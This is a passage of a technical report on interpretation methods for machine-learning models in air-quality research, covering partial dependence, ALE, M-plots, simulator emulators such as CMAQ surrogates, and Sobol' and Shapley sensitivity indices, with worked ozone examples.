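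The drawback of M-plots is that the other inputs change along the curve. In the earlier linear model with NO2 and CO, the M-plot falls by 14 ppb for every 10 ppb of NO2, compared with 10 ppb for PD, because CO rises with NO2 and the M-plot includes its effect. An input that the model ignores can have a steep M-plot if it is correlated with one that the model uses. For Apley and Zhu's tree, the M-plots of x₁ and x₂ were nearly the same, although one true effect is a straight line and the other a parabola.

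For this reason Friedman, Apley and Zhu, and Grömping all reject the M-plot as a way to show one input's effect on the prediction. An analyst who wants to describe actual hours can still use it, because M(s) estimates E[Y | X₁ = s] if the model estimates the conditional mean surface well.

### Accumulated local effects

Apley and Zhu proposed a curve that uses the same nearby records but averages changes in the prediction instead of its level. For a smooth model, the accumulated local effect is

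ALE(s) = ∫ E[∂f/∂x₁ | X₁ = z] dz − constant

with the integral running from the lowest observed value of x₁ up to s. At each value z, the formula takes the slope of the model in x₁ for the records found there and averages it. Adding up the average slopes gives the curve.

A tree ensemble has no useful slopes, since its surface consists of flat steps, so the algorithm works with differences:

1. Divide the range of the plotted input into K intervals, usually at quantiles so that each holds about the same number of records.
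2. For every record in an interval, predict twice, once with the plotted input at the interval's lower edge and once at its upper edge, leaving the other inputs alone. Subtract the first prediction from the second.
3. Average the differences within each interval.
4. Add the averages from left to right.
5. Subtract a constant so that the curve averages zero over the records.

This example applies the ozone function from the previous section, f(N, V) = 40 + 0.05 N (V − 20), to four hours in which NOx and VOC rise together. The NOx intervals are 5 to 15 ppb and 15 to 25 ppb.

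| NOx, VOC (ppb) | Prediction at lower edge | Prediction at upper edge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 10 | 37.5 | 32.5 | −5 |
| 12, 14 | 38.5 | 35.5 | −3 |
| 18, 26 | 44.5 | 47.5 | +3 |
| 22, 30 | 47.5 | 52.5 | +5 |

The averages are −4 in the lower interval and +4 in the upper one. Before the final step, the ALE curve is therefore 0 at 5 ppb of NOx, −4 at 15 and 0 at 25. The PD curve for this table is again flat at 40 ppb. An M-plot that averages the predictions within each interval rises from 36.2 to 48.2 ppb, mostly because the hours with more NOx also have more VOC.

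Each difference is between two predictions for the same record, with only the input of interest changed, so the other inputs' contribution to the level of the prediction cancels. If the model is additive, ALE and PD both recover the shape of each input's effect, but the M-plot does not.

ALE also needs only two predictions per record for a single input, however many intervals the analyst chooses. With 50 grid values per input, PD needs 25 times as many predictions as ALE for one input and 625 times as many for a pair.

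Wide ALE intervals move records further from their observed values and bring back some extrapolation, while narrow ones contain few records and give a noisy curve. Intervals set at quantiles tend to be widest in the tails, where data are sparse, so the ends of an ALE curve are the least reliable. ALE subtracts predictions at neighbouring values, so categories need an order, but an input such as land cover has no natural one.

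For two inputs, ALE uses a difference of differences across each cell of a grid, then removes the two single-input effects, so the resulting map shows only the interaction. To get a response surface, the analyst has to add back the two single-input curves and the mean prediction.

### Three curves from one function

The standard normal inputs introduced above, now with a general correlation ρ, show how far apart the methods can be. Let the model be

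f = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂

For PD, x₂ keeps its overall average of 0 whatever the value of x₁, so the average of f at x₁ = x is simply x. For the M-plot, records with x₁ = x have an average x₂ of ρx. Substituting this for x₂ gives x + ρx + ρx². For ALE, the slope of f in x₁ is 1 + x₂, which averages 1 + ρx among the records at x, and integrating that gives x + ρx²/2 up to a constant. With ρ = 0.8 the curves change as follows:

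| Curve | Formula | Change from −2 to 0 | Change from 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PD | x | 2 | 2 |
| M-plot | x + ρx + ρx² | 0.4 | 6.8 |
| ALE | x + ρx²/2 | 0.4 | 3.6 |

If ρ is 0, all three formulas reduce to x. If ρ is 0.8, the PD curve rises everywhere, but the ALE curve falls until x₁ reaches −1.25. Records with x₁ below −1.25 tend to have x₂ below −1, and raising x₁ lowers the prediction when x₂ is below −1. None of these differences comes from poor extrapolation, since the formula for f holds at every point.

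### Faithful to the model or faithful to the data

People who prefer PD want the curve to describe the fitted function. In the example, every ICE curve for x₁ is a straight line, so their average, the PD curve, is a straight line with slope 1. The ALE curve bends even though no ICE curve does, because x₁ and x₂ are correlated and the curve passes from records with low x₂ to records with high x₂ as x₁ increases. Grömping calls this a conceptual defect and argues that ALE makes the same mistake with slopes that the M-plot makes with levels. Analysts usually look at single-input curves first, so in Grömping's view these curves must make sense even when the model contains interactions.

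The four-hour ozone table shows how this can mislead. The ALE curve for NOx falls by 4 ppb and then rises by 4 ppb, but no hour behaves that way. Raising NOx from 5 to 25 ppb lowers the prediction by 10 ppb in the hour with 10 ppb of VOC and raises it by 10 ppb in the hour with 30 ppb. Apley and Zhu warn against reading an ALE curve as the response to moving one input across its whole range while the others stay fixed. They regard it as a convenient way to join local effects, each valid only near the records that produced it.

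Apley and Zhu fitted a neural network to 17,393 hours of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., with weather and calendar inputs, many of them strongly correlated. The PD curve for the "feels like" temperature rose all the way past 40 °C, whereas the ALE curve for the same network peaked at about 26 °C and then fell. The fall agrees with common sense about cycling in the heat, so the example is good evidence that an analyst can learn more from ALE about the system behind the data. It does not show that PD misdescribes the network, which may predict more rentals if someone enters a "feels like" temperature of 40 °C for a cool day in March.

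Apley and Zhu also discuss the function x₁x₂ with correlated normal inputs, for which PD is zero everywhere and ALE is a parabola. They suggest that the parabola may be more revealing, because when the correlation is strong the local effect of x₁ is mostly negative at low x₁ and mostly positive at high x₁. They then call the debate largely academic, since nobody should interpret single-input curves alone when a model has strong interactions. Grömping replies that the same defence could be made for M-plots.

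Both sides agree that PD and ALE have the same shape for additive models wherever the model's predictions are sound. The dispute matters when the plotted input both correlates and interacts with another, as NOx and VOC do. A large gap between the two curves is therefore a reason to look for an interaction, extrapolation, or both.

ALE does not settle which of two correlated inputs is responsible for an effect. The ALE curve for NO2 falls by 35 ppb for the tree that splits on NO2 and is flat for the tree that splits on CO. The PD curves show the same falls, because the fitting algorithm had already chosen between the two inputs. Zhao also objects that an ALE curve can be read as a direct effect only if the plotted input and the others have no common cause. Traffic is a common cause of NO2 and CO.

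### How much of a model the curves convey

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, compared types of curve by how well they reproduce a model's predictions. For each new record, they read the height of each input's curve at the record's value, added up the heights and compared the sum with the model's own prediction. A high R² means that the curves account for most of the variation in the model's predictions. They applied the test to 13 real data sets and four kinds of model. They also tested two other popular methods, SHAP, which divides each prediction into contributions from the inputs, and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around each record. They converted the output of both into curves by averaging the contributions at each input value.

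| Method | R² from adding the curves | R² after rescaling each curve to fit |
|---|---|---|
| PD | 0.702 | 0.805 |
| ALE | 0.713 | 0.806 |
| SHAP | 0.798 | 0.823 |
| LIME | 0.540 | 0.762 |

The difference between PD and ALE was well within the variation between data sets (p = 0.78). SHAP lost its lead on simulated data with independent inputs, where it came 0.005 behind PD. Selbæk and Hammer prove that the sum of the PD curves is the best additive summary of a model when its inputs are independent, so no other set of single-input curves should do better in that case.

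They also simulated eight inputs with pairwise correlations of 0.30, 0.60 and 0.85. For this part they report results for PD only, and measure how much the R² improves when each curve gets its own fitted scale. The improvement should be close to zero for independent inputs, and a large one indicates that correlation has distorted the curves. At a correlation of 0.30 it was between about 1 and 2 percent. At 0.85 it depended heavily on the kind of model:

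| Model | R² from adding the PD curves | Improvement from rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.905 | 3.9% |
| Boosted trees | 0.885 | 7.1% |
| Support vector machine | 0.623 | 38% |
| Neural network | 0.541 | 59% |

Selbæk and Hammer suggest, but have not tested, that leaf averages keep a tree ensemble's predictions within bounds even in regions without data, whereas smooth models can return extreme values there. If they are right, the random forests and boosted trees common in environmental work are safer to probe with PD, although bounded predictions can still be far off, as they were in Grömping's forests.

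The test scores the curves on real records, which favours curves that follow the data. For f = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ with ρ = 0.8, the sum of the two PD curves explains 69 percent of the variance of f. The M-plots explain 42 percent, because each also counts part of the other input's effect, and the ALE curves explain 98 percent. ALE scores well because x₁x₂ is close to (x₁² + x₂²)/2 when the two inputs are nearly equal, as they are in most records. The ALE sum would be badly wrong far from the diagonal, but the test has hardly any records there. The near tie on real data suggests that few of the models had a structure that suited ALE this well. The near tie may also slightly overstate PD's performance, since Selbæk and Hammer left out one data set on which the PD curves of a support vector machine did far worse than predicting the mean.

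### Choosing the curve by altering the model

Someone can deliberately manipulate a PD curve by changing a model's predictions in regions with no data. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2024), in *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning*, showed how to give a model almost any PD curve while leaving most of its predictions for real records unchanged.

They start by generating artificial records in which each input takes a random value from its observed range, independently of the others. A classifier then learns to tell real records from artificial ones. The altered model passes every query through this classifier. If the query looks real, the model returns its original prediction, and otherwise it returns a value that the attacker has chosen. Suppose that at some value of NO2 the classifier flags 40 percent of the altered records in the PD calculation, that the predictions for the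 other 60 percent average 60 ppb of ozone, and that the attacker wants the curve to pass through 45. The value to return for the flagged records is

(45 − 0.6 × 60) / 0.4 = 22.5 ppb

Repeating this at every grid value produces the whole curve.

Xin and colleagues used the method on a model of French car insurance claims, fitted to about 100,000 records, in which the driver's age had a correlation of 0.92 with the number of years since getting a licence. The altered model had nearly flat PD curves for the driver's age and the car's value. They did the same for age and race in a model that predicts reoffending among people screened by the authorities in Florida, where age's strongest correlation with another input was only −0.58.

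Several weak correlations together can be enough to make partial dependence curves misleading. Xin and colleagues simulated six inputs with a correlation of 0.3 between each pair, and a response equal to the sum of the first five inputs plus noise. They altered a model to flatten the curve for the first input and to give the sixth, which has no effect, a rising curve with a target slope of 2. The altered model kept the original prediction for 92 percent of held-out records. The correlations would have been hard to see in a scatter plot of any two inputs, which would have looked like an ordinary round cloud.

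The attack requires the plotted input to depend on the others and assumes that whoever checks the model cannot read the code. It can also return implausible values for flagged records, such as a negative concentration. Plotting every ICE curve exposed the manipulation in the reoffending model, but plotting only the 10th and 90th percentiles of the curves largely hid it. An ALE curve should be much harder to manipulate this way because it is computed from predictions close to real records.

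The result matters to environmental scientists even though few have a motive to falsify a PD curve, because ordinary model fitting can also produce a misleading one. When inputs are correlated, accuracy on real records, even held-out ones, barely constrains the predictions that shape the curve.

### Checking the support

The simplest check is to show the data on the plot. For one input, tick marks along the axis show where the records are, and Grömping recommends plotting PD with its ICE curves and a dot marking each record's observed value. If the dots lie in a band that slopes one way while most of each ICE curve slopes the other way, the average comes largely from extrapolation. For a surface over NOx and VOC, the data can be shown as a scatter plot over the contours, or the map can leave blank any cell with fewer than a set number of hours.

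A stricter version limits the plot to the convex hull of the training data, the area inside a rubber band stretched around all the points. Migliavacca, Musavi and colleagues (2021) did this in *The three major axes of terrestrial ecosystem function*, a study of carbon, water and energy exchange at 203 sites around the world. They used random forests to relate patterns of ecosystem function to nine climate and vegetation variables.

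Restricting a two-input surface to the convex hull of the data removes the worst corners but not every unsupported point. If the data form two separate clusters or a curved band, the hull includes the empty space between the clusters or inside the curve. For a single input, the hull is the range from the lowest value to the highest, so it doesn't exclude unrealistic combinations with other inputs. The same limitation applies to two-input surfaces because the hull covers only the plotted inputs. A pair of NOx and VOC values inside the hull may still be impossible in a record from a cold, windy night.

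PD within subgroups accounts for an input that is not plotted but is correlated with the plotted one. The analyst splits the records into groups by that input and computes a PD curve for each group over the plotted input's range in that group. In the example with ρ = 0.8, splitting the records at x₂ = 0 gives straight lines with slopes of about 0.2 for the lower group and 1.8 for the upper one. These lines show the interaction directly, whereas PD over all the records averages the slopes to 1 and ALE turns the difference between them into a bend.

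Grömping tried this on the forest with the larger error in the simulation described earlier. The overall PD curve was almost flat, although the true curve rises. With the records split into four groups, the curve rose in three and fell slightly in the fourth, while the true curve rises in all four. Splitting the records recovered most of the pattern but could not correct the model's errors. Grömping also split a forest's curves for engine displacement by horsepower, using data on 392 cars. Predicted fuel economy fell steeply with displacement among the least powerful cars and hardly at all among the most powerful.

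With many inputs, no plot can show whether an altered record resembles a real one, so the analyst needs a numerical measure. Scientists who extend a model from field plots to a whole region have the same problem, and some map the model's area of applicability, the conditions similar enough to the training data for its tested accuracy to hold. One way is to put all inputs on a common scale, weight them by their importance to the model and find the distance from each new point to the nearest training record. Dividing this distance by the average distance between training records makes it comparable across data sets. The cutoff can be based on how far held-out records typically lie from the records used for fitting in cross-validation.

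The analyst can apply the same calculation to the altered records behind a PD curve, plotting beneath the curve the share of records at each grid value that fall inside the area of applicability. The classifier that Xin and colleagues built for their attack could also be used, since it separates real combinations from invented ones. It may detect a single mismatched pair of inputs that would have little effect on a distance computed over twenty inputs. Where the share is small, the analyst can cut the curve off or replace it with subgroup curves that stay within the data.

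## Surrogates of simulators and variance-based sensitivity indices

Partial dependence evaluates a model at combinations of conditions that a field dataset may lack, because nobody chose the conditions at the monitor. In a computer simulation, the analyst chooses them. A chemical transport model, which calculates how pollutants move and react over a region, can be run with any combination of emissions, including high NOx with low VOC. However, according to Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A LASSO-based reduced-form CMAQ model for predicting ozone and PM2.5 responses*, one widely used model, the Community Multiscale Air Quality Modeling System (CMAQ), can take days on a typical server to simulate one control policy over several months. Analysts therefore run the simulator a limited number of times, fit a fast model to the results and analyze that model instead.

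### Three meanings of "surrogate"

Many engineers call the fast model a surrogate. The word also refers to two other kinds of model, and the three differ in what they are fitted to.

| Kind | Fitted to | Stands in for | How to check an altered prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulator | Runs of a simulator | The simulator | Run the simulator with those inputs |
| Observational surrogate | Field measurements | The real system | Rarely possible, since nobody can repeat the hour with different air |
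| Interpretable surrogate | Predictions of a black-box model | The black-box model | Query the black-box model |

The kind of surrogate depends on what a model is fitted to and how it is used, not on the algorithm. A random forest fitted to CMAQ output is an emulator. A random forest fitted to a monitor's records becomes an observational surrogate when someone perturbs its inputs as if it were a simulator. A five-leaf tree fitted to either forest's predictions is an interpretable surrogate.

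Authors seldom use "surrogate" in all three senses. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, reserve it for emulators and explicitly exclude simplified proxies. Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues (2023), in *Position Paper*, use it for those proxies, which they divide into global ones, trained over the whole input space, and local ones such as LIME. A reader who finds a "surrogate with R² of 0.98" in an ozone paper therefore needs to know what was compared to get that value. For an interpretable surrogate, it measures how well a simple model imitates a complicated one, which may itself be wrong about ozone.

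### Building an emulator

The analysis starts with a list of inputs and a range for each. Lee and colleagues used emissions from seven sectors, such as road traffic and solvents, in each of 17 South Korean regions. That gave 119 inputs, each a factor between 0.5 and 1.5 that multiplies the baseline emissions. The choice of ranges matters because the emulator extrapolates outside them.

The next step is to choose the design, the set of input combinations at which to run the simulator. Analysts use space-filling designs, most commonly the Latin hypercube, because a regular grid needs too many runs (59,049 for three levels of just ten inputs). For n runs, a Latin hypercube divides each input's range into n equal slices, places exactly one run in each slice and pairs the slices of different inputs at random. With five runs and inputs that range from 0.5 to 1.5, each input takes one value between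 0.5 and 0.7, one between 0.7 and 0.9, and so on. Adding inputs does not increase the number of runs needed to cover every slice, but the runs then lie further apart.

After running the simulator, the analyst fits a model to the table of inputs and outputs. A Gaussian process, also known as kriging, treats the output as a smooth random surface on which nearby points have similar heights. With a single run of output y, the prediction at a new point is

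μ + r (y − μ), with standard deviation σ√(1 − r²)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation assumed for the surface, and r is the correlation between the two points, which shrinks as they move apart. If μ is 40 ppb, σ is 10 ppb, the run gave 50 ppb and r is 0.8, the prediction is 48 ppb with a standard deviation of 6. With many runs, the calculation weights all of them by their correlations with the new point and with each other. The standard deviation falls to zero at the runs themselves, provided the simulator always returns the same output for the same inputs.

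Tree ensembles also work, but they approximate a smooth response with flat steps and so tend to need more runs. Sparse regression suits problems with many inputs and few runs. The LASSO, the best-known version, minimises the squared error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute coefficients, which sets many coefficients to exactly zero. Lee and colleagues had more inputs than the 100 runs they used to fit their models, and the LASSO predicted annual average ozone with a typical error of 0.16 ppb, compared with 0.18 for a support vector machine and 0.20 for boosted trees. For fine particles (PM2.5), its error was about a third of theirs.

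The analyst then tests the emulator on simulator runs left out of the fitting, usually by calculating the root mean square error (RMSE). If the emulator also supplies a standard deviation, that needs a separate test. Saves, Palar and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems*, divide each squared error by the variance the emulator predicted for that run, average the ratios and take the absolute value of the natural logarithm of the average. A result near zero means the stated uncertainty is about right. If the errors are typically twice the stated standard deviation, the average ratio is about 4 and the result is about 1.4.

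Saves and colleagues caution that some simulators, such as models of many interacting people or animals, return different outputs from the same inputs, so an emulator's apparent sensitivities may be noise. They also caution that emulators with the same accuracy can differ in how they use their inputs. With an emulator, unlike an observational surrogate, the analyst can settle such a disagreement by running the simulator where the emulators differ most.

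### What the curve of an emulator shows

Once an emulator has passed its tests, the analyst can compute partial dependence with the inputs varying independently over the design. The records created for the curve then lie in the region the design was meant to fill. The choice between PD, M-plots and ALE also matters little, because all three curves have the same shape when the inputs are independent.

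The curve also has a causal meaning, but only for the simulator. Raising an emission factor in CMAQ affects other quantities only through the model's own equations, so PD from an accurate emulator shows how the simulator responds on average when someone changes that input.

The average still depends on the ranges chosen for the other inputs, just as it depends on the mix of records in field data. In the ozone function from earlier sections, f(N, V) = 40 + 0.05 N (V − 20), widening the VOC range from 10–30 ppb to 10–50 ppb turns the flat PD curve for NOx into a rising one.

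An emulator can match its simulator closely even if the simulator is wrong. On held-out scenarios, Lee and colleagues' hourly emulator differed from CMAQ by about 0.1 ppb of ozone on average. Compared with South Korean monitors in four months of 2017, CMAQ had errors of 11.4 to 18.5 ppb and underestimated ozone by 4.7 to 12.8 ppb. Errors in ozone levels need not carry over in full to the response to emissions, and Lee and colleagues use CMAQ as a reference for relative changes. Still, conclusions about the air over Seoul drawn from the emulator's curves depend far more on CMAQ's chemistry and emissions data than on how closely the emulator fits CMAQ.

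### First-order and total indices

With dozens of inputs, analysts want a number for each as well as a curve. The most common choices are the Sobol' indices, which divide up the variance of the output. Suppose the inputs vary independently over their ranges, so that the output Y varies too. The first-order index of input j is

Sⱼ = Var(E[Y | Xⱼ]) / Var(Y)

and its total index is

Tⱼ = E[Var(Y | X₋ⱼ)] / Var(Y)

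where X₋ⱼ stands for all the inputs except j. The first-order index is the share of the output variance that would disappear, on average, if someone learned the true value of Xⱼ. The total index is the share that would remain if someone learned everything except Xⱼ. It includes the effect of Xⱼ alone and all its interactions, so a large gap between the two indices is a sign of strong interaction, as *Kernel-based ANOVA decomposition and Shapley effects* (2021) notes.

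Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, distinguish two uses of variance-based sensitivity indices. Analysts can use the first-order index to find the inputs most worth measuring better. To find inputs they can safely fix at a constant, they need the total index, because an input with no effect of its own may still interact with others.

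Both indices come directly from curves that the report has already defined. When the inputs are independent, learning that Xⱼ = s does not change the distribution of the others, so E[Y | Xⱼ = s] is the average of f(s, C) over all C, which is PD(s). Therefore

Sⱼ = variance of the PD curve / Var(Y)

Fixing all the other inputs and letting Xⱼ vary traces out one ICE curve. Therefore

Tⱼ = average variance of the ICE curves / Var(Y)

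In both formulas, the variance along a curve must be calculated over the distribution of Xⱼ, so an evenly spaced grid gives the right answer only if that distribution is uniform.

In the example with four records, the predictions are 35, 30, 45 and 50 ppb, and their variance is 62.5. The PD curve for VOC takes the values 32.5 and 47.5, with a variance of 56.25, so its first-order index is 0.9. The PD curve for NOx is flat, so its first-order index is 0. Every ICE curve for NOx takes two values 5 ppb apart, with a variance of 6.25, so its total index is 0.1, all of which is due to its interaction with VOC. The total index of VOC includes the same interaction and is 1.0.

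An analyst choosing which input to measure more accurately would therefore pick VOC, and fixing NOx at a constant would remove a tenth of the output variance. The indices don't show the direction or shape of an input's effect, so analysts also need the ICE plot to see the two opposing regimes.

A program can estimate the indices by sampling pairs of input combinations. If the combinations in each pair differ only in Xⱼ, half the average squared difference between their outputs estimates the numerator of Tⱼ. In the four-record example, the outputs of a random pair for NOx are equal half the time and differ by 5 ppb otherwise, so the average squared difference is 12.5 and half of it is 6.25, as before. Pairs that share only Xⱼ give the first-order index in a similar way. A standard scheme estimates both indices for m inputs with N(m + 2) evaluations, where N is the number of sampled starting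 points. With ten inputs and N = 10,000, that is 120,000 evaluations, which takes seconds with many emulators but is infeasible with CMAQ.

### Indices from ICE curves

The ICE-based measure of Palar and colleagues, introduced earlier, averages the standard deviations of the ICE curves, whereas the total index averages their variances. The difference can change a ranking. They compared the measures on Goldstein and colleagues' simulated function, in which the slope in X₂ is −5 or +5 depending on the sign of X₃:

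| | X₁ | X₂ | X₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order index | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Total index | 0.003 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| Average standard deviation of ICE curves | 0.116 | 2.908 | 2.505 |
| Spread of those standard deviations | 0 | 0 | 1.449 |

The total index ranks X₂ and X₃ equally, because nearly all the variance comes from their interaction, which the index counts for both. The ICE-based measure ranks X₂ higher, because every ICE curve for X₂ is equally steep, while those for X₃ range from flat, when X₂ is near zero, to a jump of almost 10. Adding the squares of the average and the spread gives the average variance, which is 8.5 for X₂ and 8.4 for X₃, a difference due only to the grid approximation. Reporting both rows therefore gives the information in the total index in the units of the response, which an ozone scientist can judge more easily than a share of variance. This takes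 more computation, because each ICE curve needs a prediction at every grid value.

### One problem in two literatures

The link between PD and the first-order index supports Scholbeck and colleagues' broader argument that interpreting a machine-learning model is a form of sensitivity analysis. They trace the idea of splitting a function into contributions from single inputs, pairs of inputs and so on to the statistician Wassily Hoeffding in 1948. Sensitivity analysts built the Sobol' indices on that decomposition, and machine-learning researchers later redeveloped it in the form of partial dependence, often without knowing the earlier work.

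Machine learning could borrow two practices from sensitivity analysis. Sensitivity analysts state beforehand what "important" means for the task, and they often screen many inputs with a fast method before turning to indices that are slower to compute for the few that remain. They can in turn draw ICE and ALE curves for a physics-based simulator, since these methods need only inputs and outputs.

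The two fields differ most in their inputs. Scholbeck and colleagues observe that sensitivity analysts can usually query a process-based model anywhere in its input space, which is not true of a model trained on correlated data. They also leave causality out of their framework. The shared mathematics is therefore a good reason to reuse methods but not to carry over interpretations. A Sobol' index for CMAQ describes equations that scientists wrote to represent the atmosphere, whereas the same index for a random forest fitted to monitoring data describes only the fitted model.

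### Correlated inputs and Shapley effects

With field data, the inputs are almost never independent, and the Sobol' indices lose their simple reading. Take f = x₁ + x₂, with both inputs normal, of variance 1 and with a correlation of 0.8. The variance of f is 3.6. Someone who learns x₁ also learns a good deal about x₂, so E[f | x₁] = 1.8 x₁, with a variance of 3.24. Someone who already knows x₂ has little left to learn from x₁, whose remaining variance is 0.36. The resulting shares for x₁, which are the same for x₂, are:

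| Quantity | Share of the variance of f |
|---|---|
| First-order index | 0.90 |
| Variance of the PD curve | 0.28 |
| Total index | 0.10 |
| Shapley effect | 0.50 |

The two first-order indices add up to 1.8, and the two total indices to 0.2. *On quantile oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) warns that first-order effects can sum to more than the output variance and total effects to less. The total index is now smaller than the first-order index, so their difference no longer measures interaction. The first-order index also no longer corresponds to PD and instead measures the variance of the M-plot.

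Statisticians have tried to modify the variance decomposition itself to handle dependent inputs. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, point out that one such modification can give an input negative importance, which would rank it below an input that the function ignores. They add that it requires data without holes, and that even correlated normal inputs violate its conditions.

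They recommend the Shapley value, a rule from economics for dividing what a team earns among its members. Here the team is the set of inputs, and the earnings of any group of inputs are the variance of E[Y | those inputs]. Inputs join the group one at a time, and each receives the increase in earnings when it joins. Averaging over every possible order of joining gives the Shapley effect. With two inputs, the share for the first is

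φ₁ / Var(Y) = ½ (1 + S₁ − S₂)

Shapley effects are never negative and add up to the full output variance. When the inputs are independent, each effect lies between the first-order and total indices, because the Shapley rule splits every interaction equally among the inputs involved. In the four-record example, the Shapley effect is 0.05 for NOx and 0.95 for VOC.

The weakness of the rule is that an input can receive a share without affecting the function. Owen and Prieur work out the case f = x₁, where x₂ has no effect on f but has correlation ρ with x₁. The Shapley effect of x₂ is ρ²/2, which is 0.32 for a correlation of 0.8. If a model used only NO2, Shapley effects could thus attribute about a third of its variance to CO. Owen and Prieur regard equal shares as reasonable when each of two inputs determines the other exactly, since the function then depends equally on either. That reasoning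 suits an analyst who wants to know which inputs carry information about ozone, but not one who wants to know which inputs the model uses or what a control measure would do. Proportional marginal effects are an alternative designed to give an unused input no share. *Shapley effects and proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2023) applies them to radiation doses from CT scans.

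Shapley effects also take a lot of computation, because the formula needs a value for every group of inputs. Ten inputs form 1,023 groups and 20 inputs form more than a million. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with dependent inputs* (2018) therefore pairs the calculation with a kriging emulator.

### Changing one input at a time

Many modellers avoid all of this by changing one input at a time from a baseline to its lowest and highest values. For ten inputs this takes only 21 runs, and any change in the output must come from the input that was changed. Saltelli and colleagues nevertheless call the practice perfunctory unless the model is known to be linear.

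Their objection is geometric and goes back to *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*. Scale every input to run from 0 to 1, so that the possible combinations fill a cube, and put the baseline at the centre. Moving one input at a time reaches the middle of each face and never a corner. All the runs lie within a ball of radius ½ that just touches the faces. In three dimensions this ball holds about 52 percent of the cube's volume. In ten dimensions it holds

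π⁵ / (5! × 2¹⁰) ≈ 0.0025

or a quarter of one percent. The runs do not even fill the ball, since they all lie on a cross through its centre.

The volume figure is limited evidence against the one-at-a-time design, because any design with a practical number of runs leaves a ten-dimensional cube almost empty, even a Latin hypercube with a few hundred runs. Unlike a Latin hypercube, the one-at-a-time design never changes two inputs together, so it cannot reveal an interaction. In the ozone function with a baseline of V = 20, changing NOx over any range leaves the prediction at exactly 40 ppb. A modeller relying on this design would drop NOx, although it shifts ozone by 5 ppb at either end of the VOC range.

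A one-at-a-time curve is an ICE curve for a single record, the baseline. PD and ICE plots also vary one input at a time, but from many starting points. Saltelli and colleagues classify methods that sample changes at many locations as global, so they would presumably count an ICE plot over a well-spread design as global.

Their survey covered 280 highly cited papers from 2012 to 2017 that dealt with sensitivity analysis. Of these, 41 percent used global methods, 34 percent used the weaker practice of moving one input at a time, and the rest were unclear or contained no sensitivity analysis. Only about 7 percent of the models were clearly linear. Among the 78 papers in environmental science, 31 used global methods and 22 moved one input at a time. They attribute the use of the weaker practice partly to modellers' trust in their baseline and to simulators crashing more often when many inputs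 change at once.

### Emulators of air-quality models

The experimental design and the form of the fit largely determine what an analyst can learn from an emulator of a chemical transport model. Lee and colleagues ran CMAQ for 118 emission scenarios drawn from a Latin hypercube. They trained on 100 scenarios, tested on the other 18, and repeated the random split ten times. They fitted a separate LASSO model for each grid cell in each hour, or more than 16 million models for ozone alone.

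The R² of 0.9998 is calculated over all cells and hours together. Much of the pooled variation is between places and times of day, and each model reproduces that part simply by fitting its own average. The error of 0.1 ppb and the largest error for any single cell and hour, 4.5 ppb, are more informative.

Lee and colleagues measured the inputs' influence on the emulator's ozone predictions by adding up absolute coefficients, and road traffic and other mobile sources accounted for 61.8 percent of the total. More traffic emissions meant less ozone, as in a VOC-limited area. Cutting the five most influential inputs for Seoul by 10 percent raised predicted ozone there from 12.0 to 13.2 ppb. Lee and colleagues check this against two CMAQ scenarios in which traffic emissions in Seoul and the surrounding province were about 40 percent higher and ozone was 2.4 to 2.8 ppb lower. All the other inputs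 also differed from the baseline in those scenarios, so a CMAQ run that changed only the five inputs would be a stronger test.

Lee and colleagues scaled the inputs independently, so the emulator separates the inputs' influences well, but they caution that real emission changes are linked across sectors and regions. They also scaled all the pollutants from a sector together, so the emulator cannot distinguish a cut in NOx from a cut in VOC. The LASSO emulator is linear in the emission factors after a transformation that preserves order, so for any one cell and hour the predicted ozone can only rise or only fall as an input increases.

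CMAQ's ozone response to NOx cuts can change direction. *Predicting the Nonlinear Response of PM2.5 and Ozone to Precursor Emission Changes* (Kelly, Jang and colleagues, 2021) examined the eastern United States in January 2016. In CMAQ, a 40 percent cut in NOx raised average urban ozone by 0.7 ppb, while a complete cut lowered it by 2.8 ppb. The paper's emulator uses polynomials with a squared NOx term, which can reproduce this reversal. Kelly and colleagues fitted it to 22 runs, 19 of them from an evenly spread sequence of emission ratios between 0 and 1.2, and tested it on 30 others. It agreed closely with CMAQ except when emissions fell by nearly 100 percent, where it predicted too much January ozone. They recommend adding runs near that extreme if deep cuts matter.

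An emulator can need fewer simulator runs when it answers a narrower question. Real, Megaritis and colleagues (2024), in *Atlas of ozone chemical regimes in Europe*, used an emulator called the Air Control Toolbox, which a French institute refits every day to about a dozen runs of the CHIMERE transport model. Its inputs are emission cuts in four sectors, applied uniformly across Europe. Because it is refitted daily, it does not need the weather as an input. Its relative error against CHIMERE is below 1 percent for three quarters of grid points and days and never exceeds 10 percent, though Real and colleagues note that CHIMERE has its own errors against measurements. They used the emulator to draw contour plots of ozone for 22 cities, with cuts in industry on one axis and in road transport on the other. These plots resemble an EKMA diagram, but their axes are sectors that a government can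 regulate.

Modellers usually need larger designs to estimate Sobol' indices for uncertain inputs. For a simulation of a July 2006 ozone episode in the United Kingdom, modellers screened 223 CMAQ inputs and kept the 30 most influential, which included emissions, reaction rates and pollution arriving from outside the region. They then added the rate at which ozone deposits on surfaces, for a total of 31. They ran CMAQ at 576 points of a Latin hypercube and computed variance-based indices from Gaussian process emulators of the output. Estimating the indices directly from CMAQ, with 10,000 starting points, would have taken 330,000 runs.

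Palar and colleagues give a complete example for an offshore wind turbine, where the inputs describe wind and waves and the output is a bending load on the tower. They fitted a polynomial emulator to 2,000 simulator runs and obtained an R² of 0.97 on 500 other runs. Wind speed was the most influential input by every measure, and the strongest interaction was between wind direction and wave height. The interactions appeared weaker in the Sobol' indices than in the PD-based measures because variance squares the effects, which magnifies the contribution of the most influential input.

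### How emulator error reaches the indices

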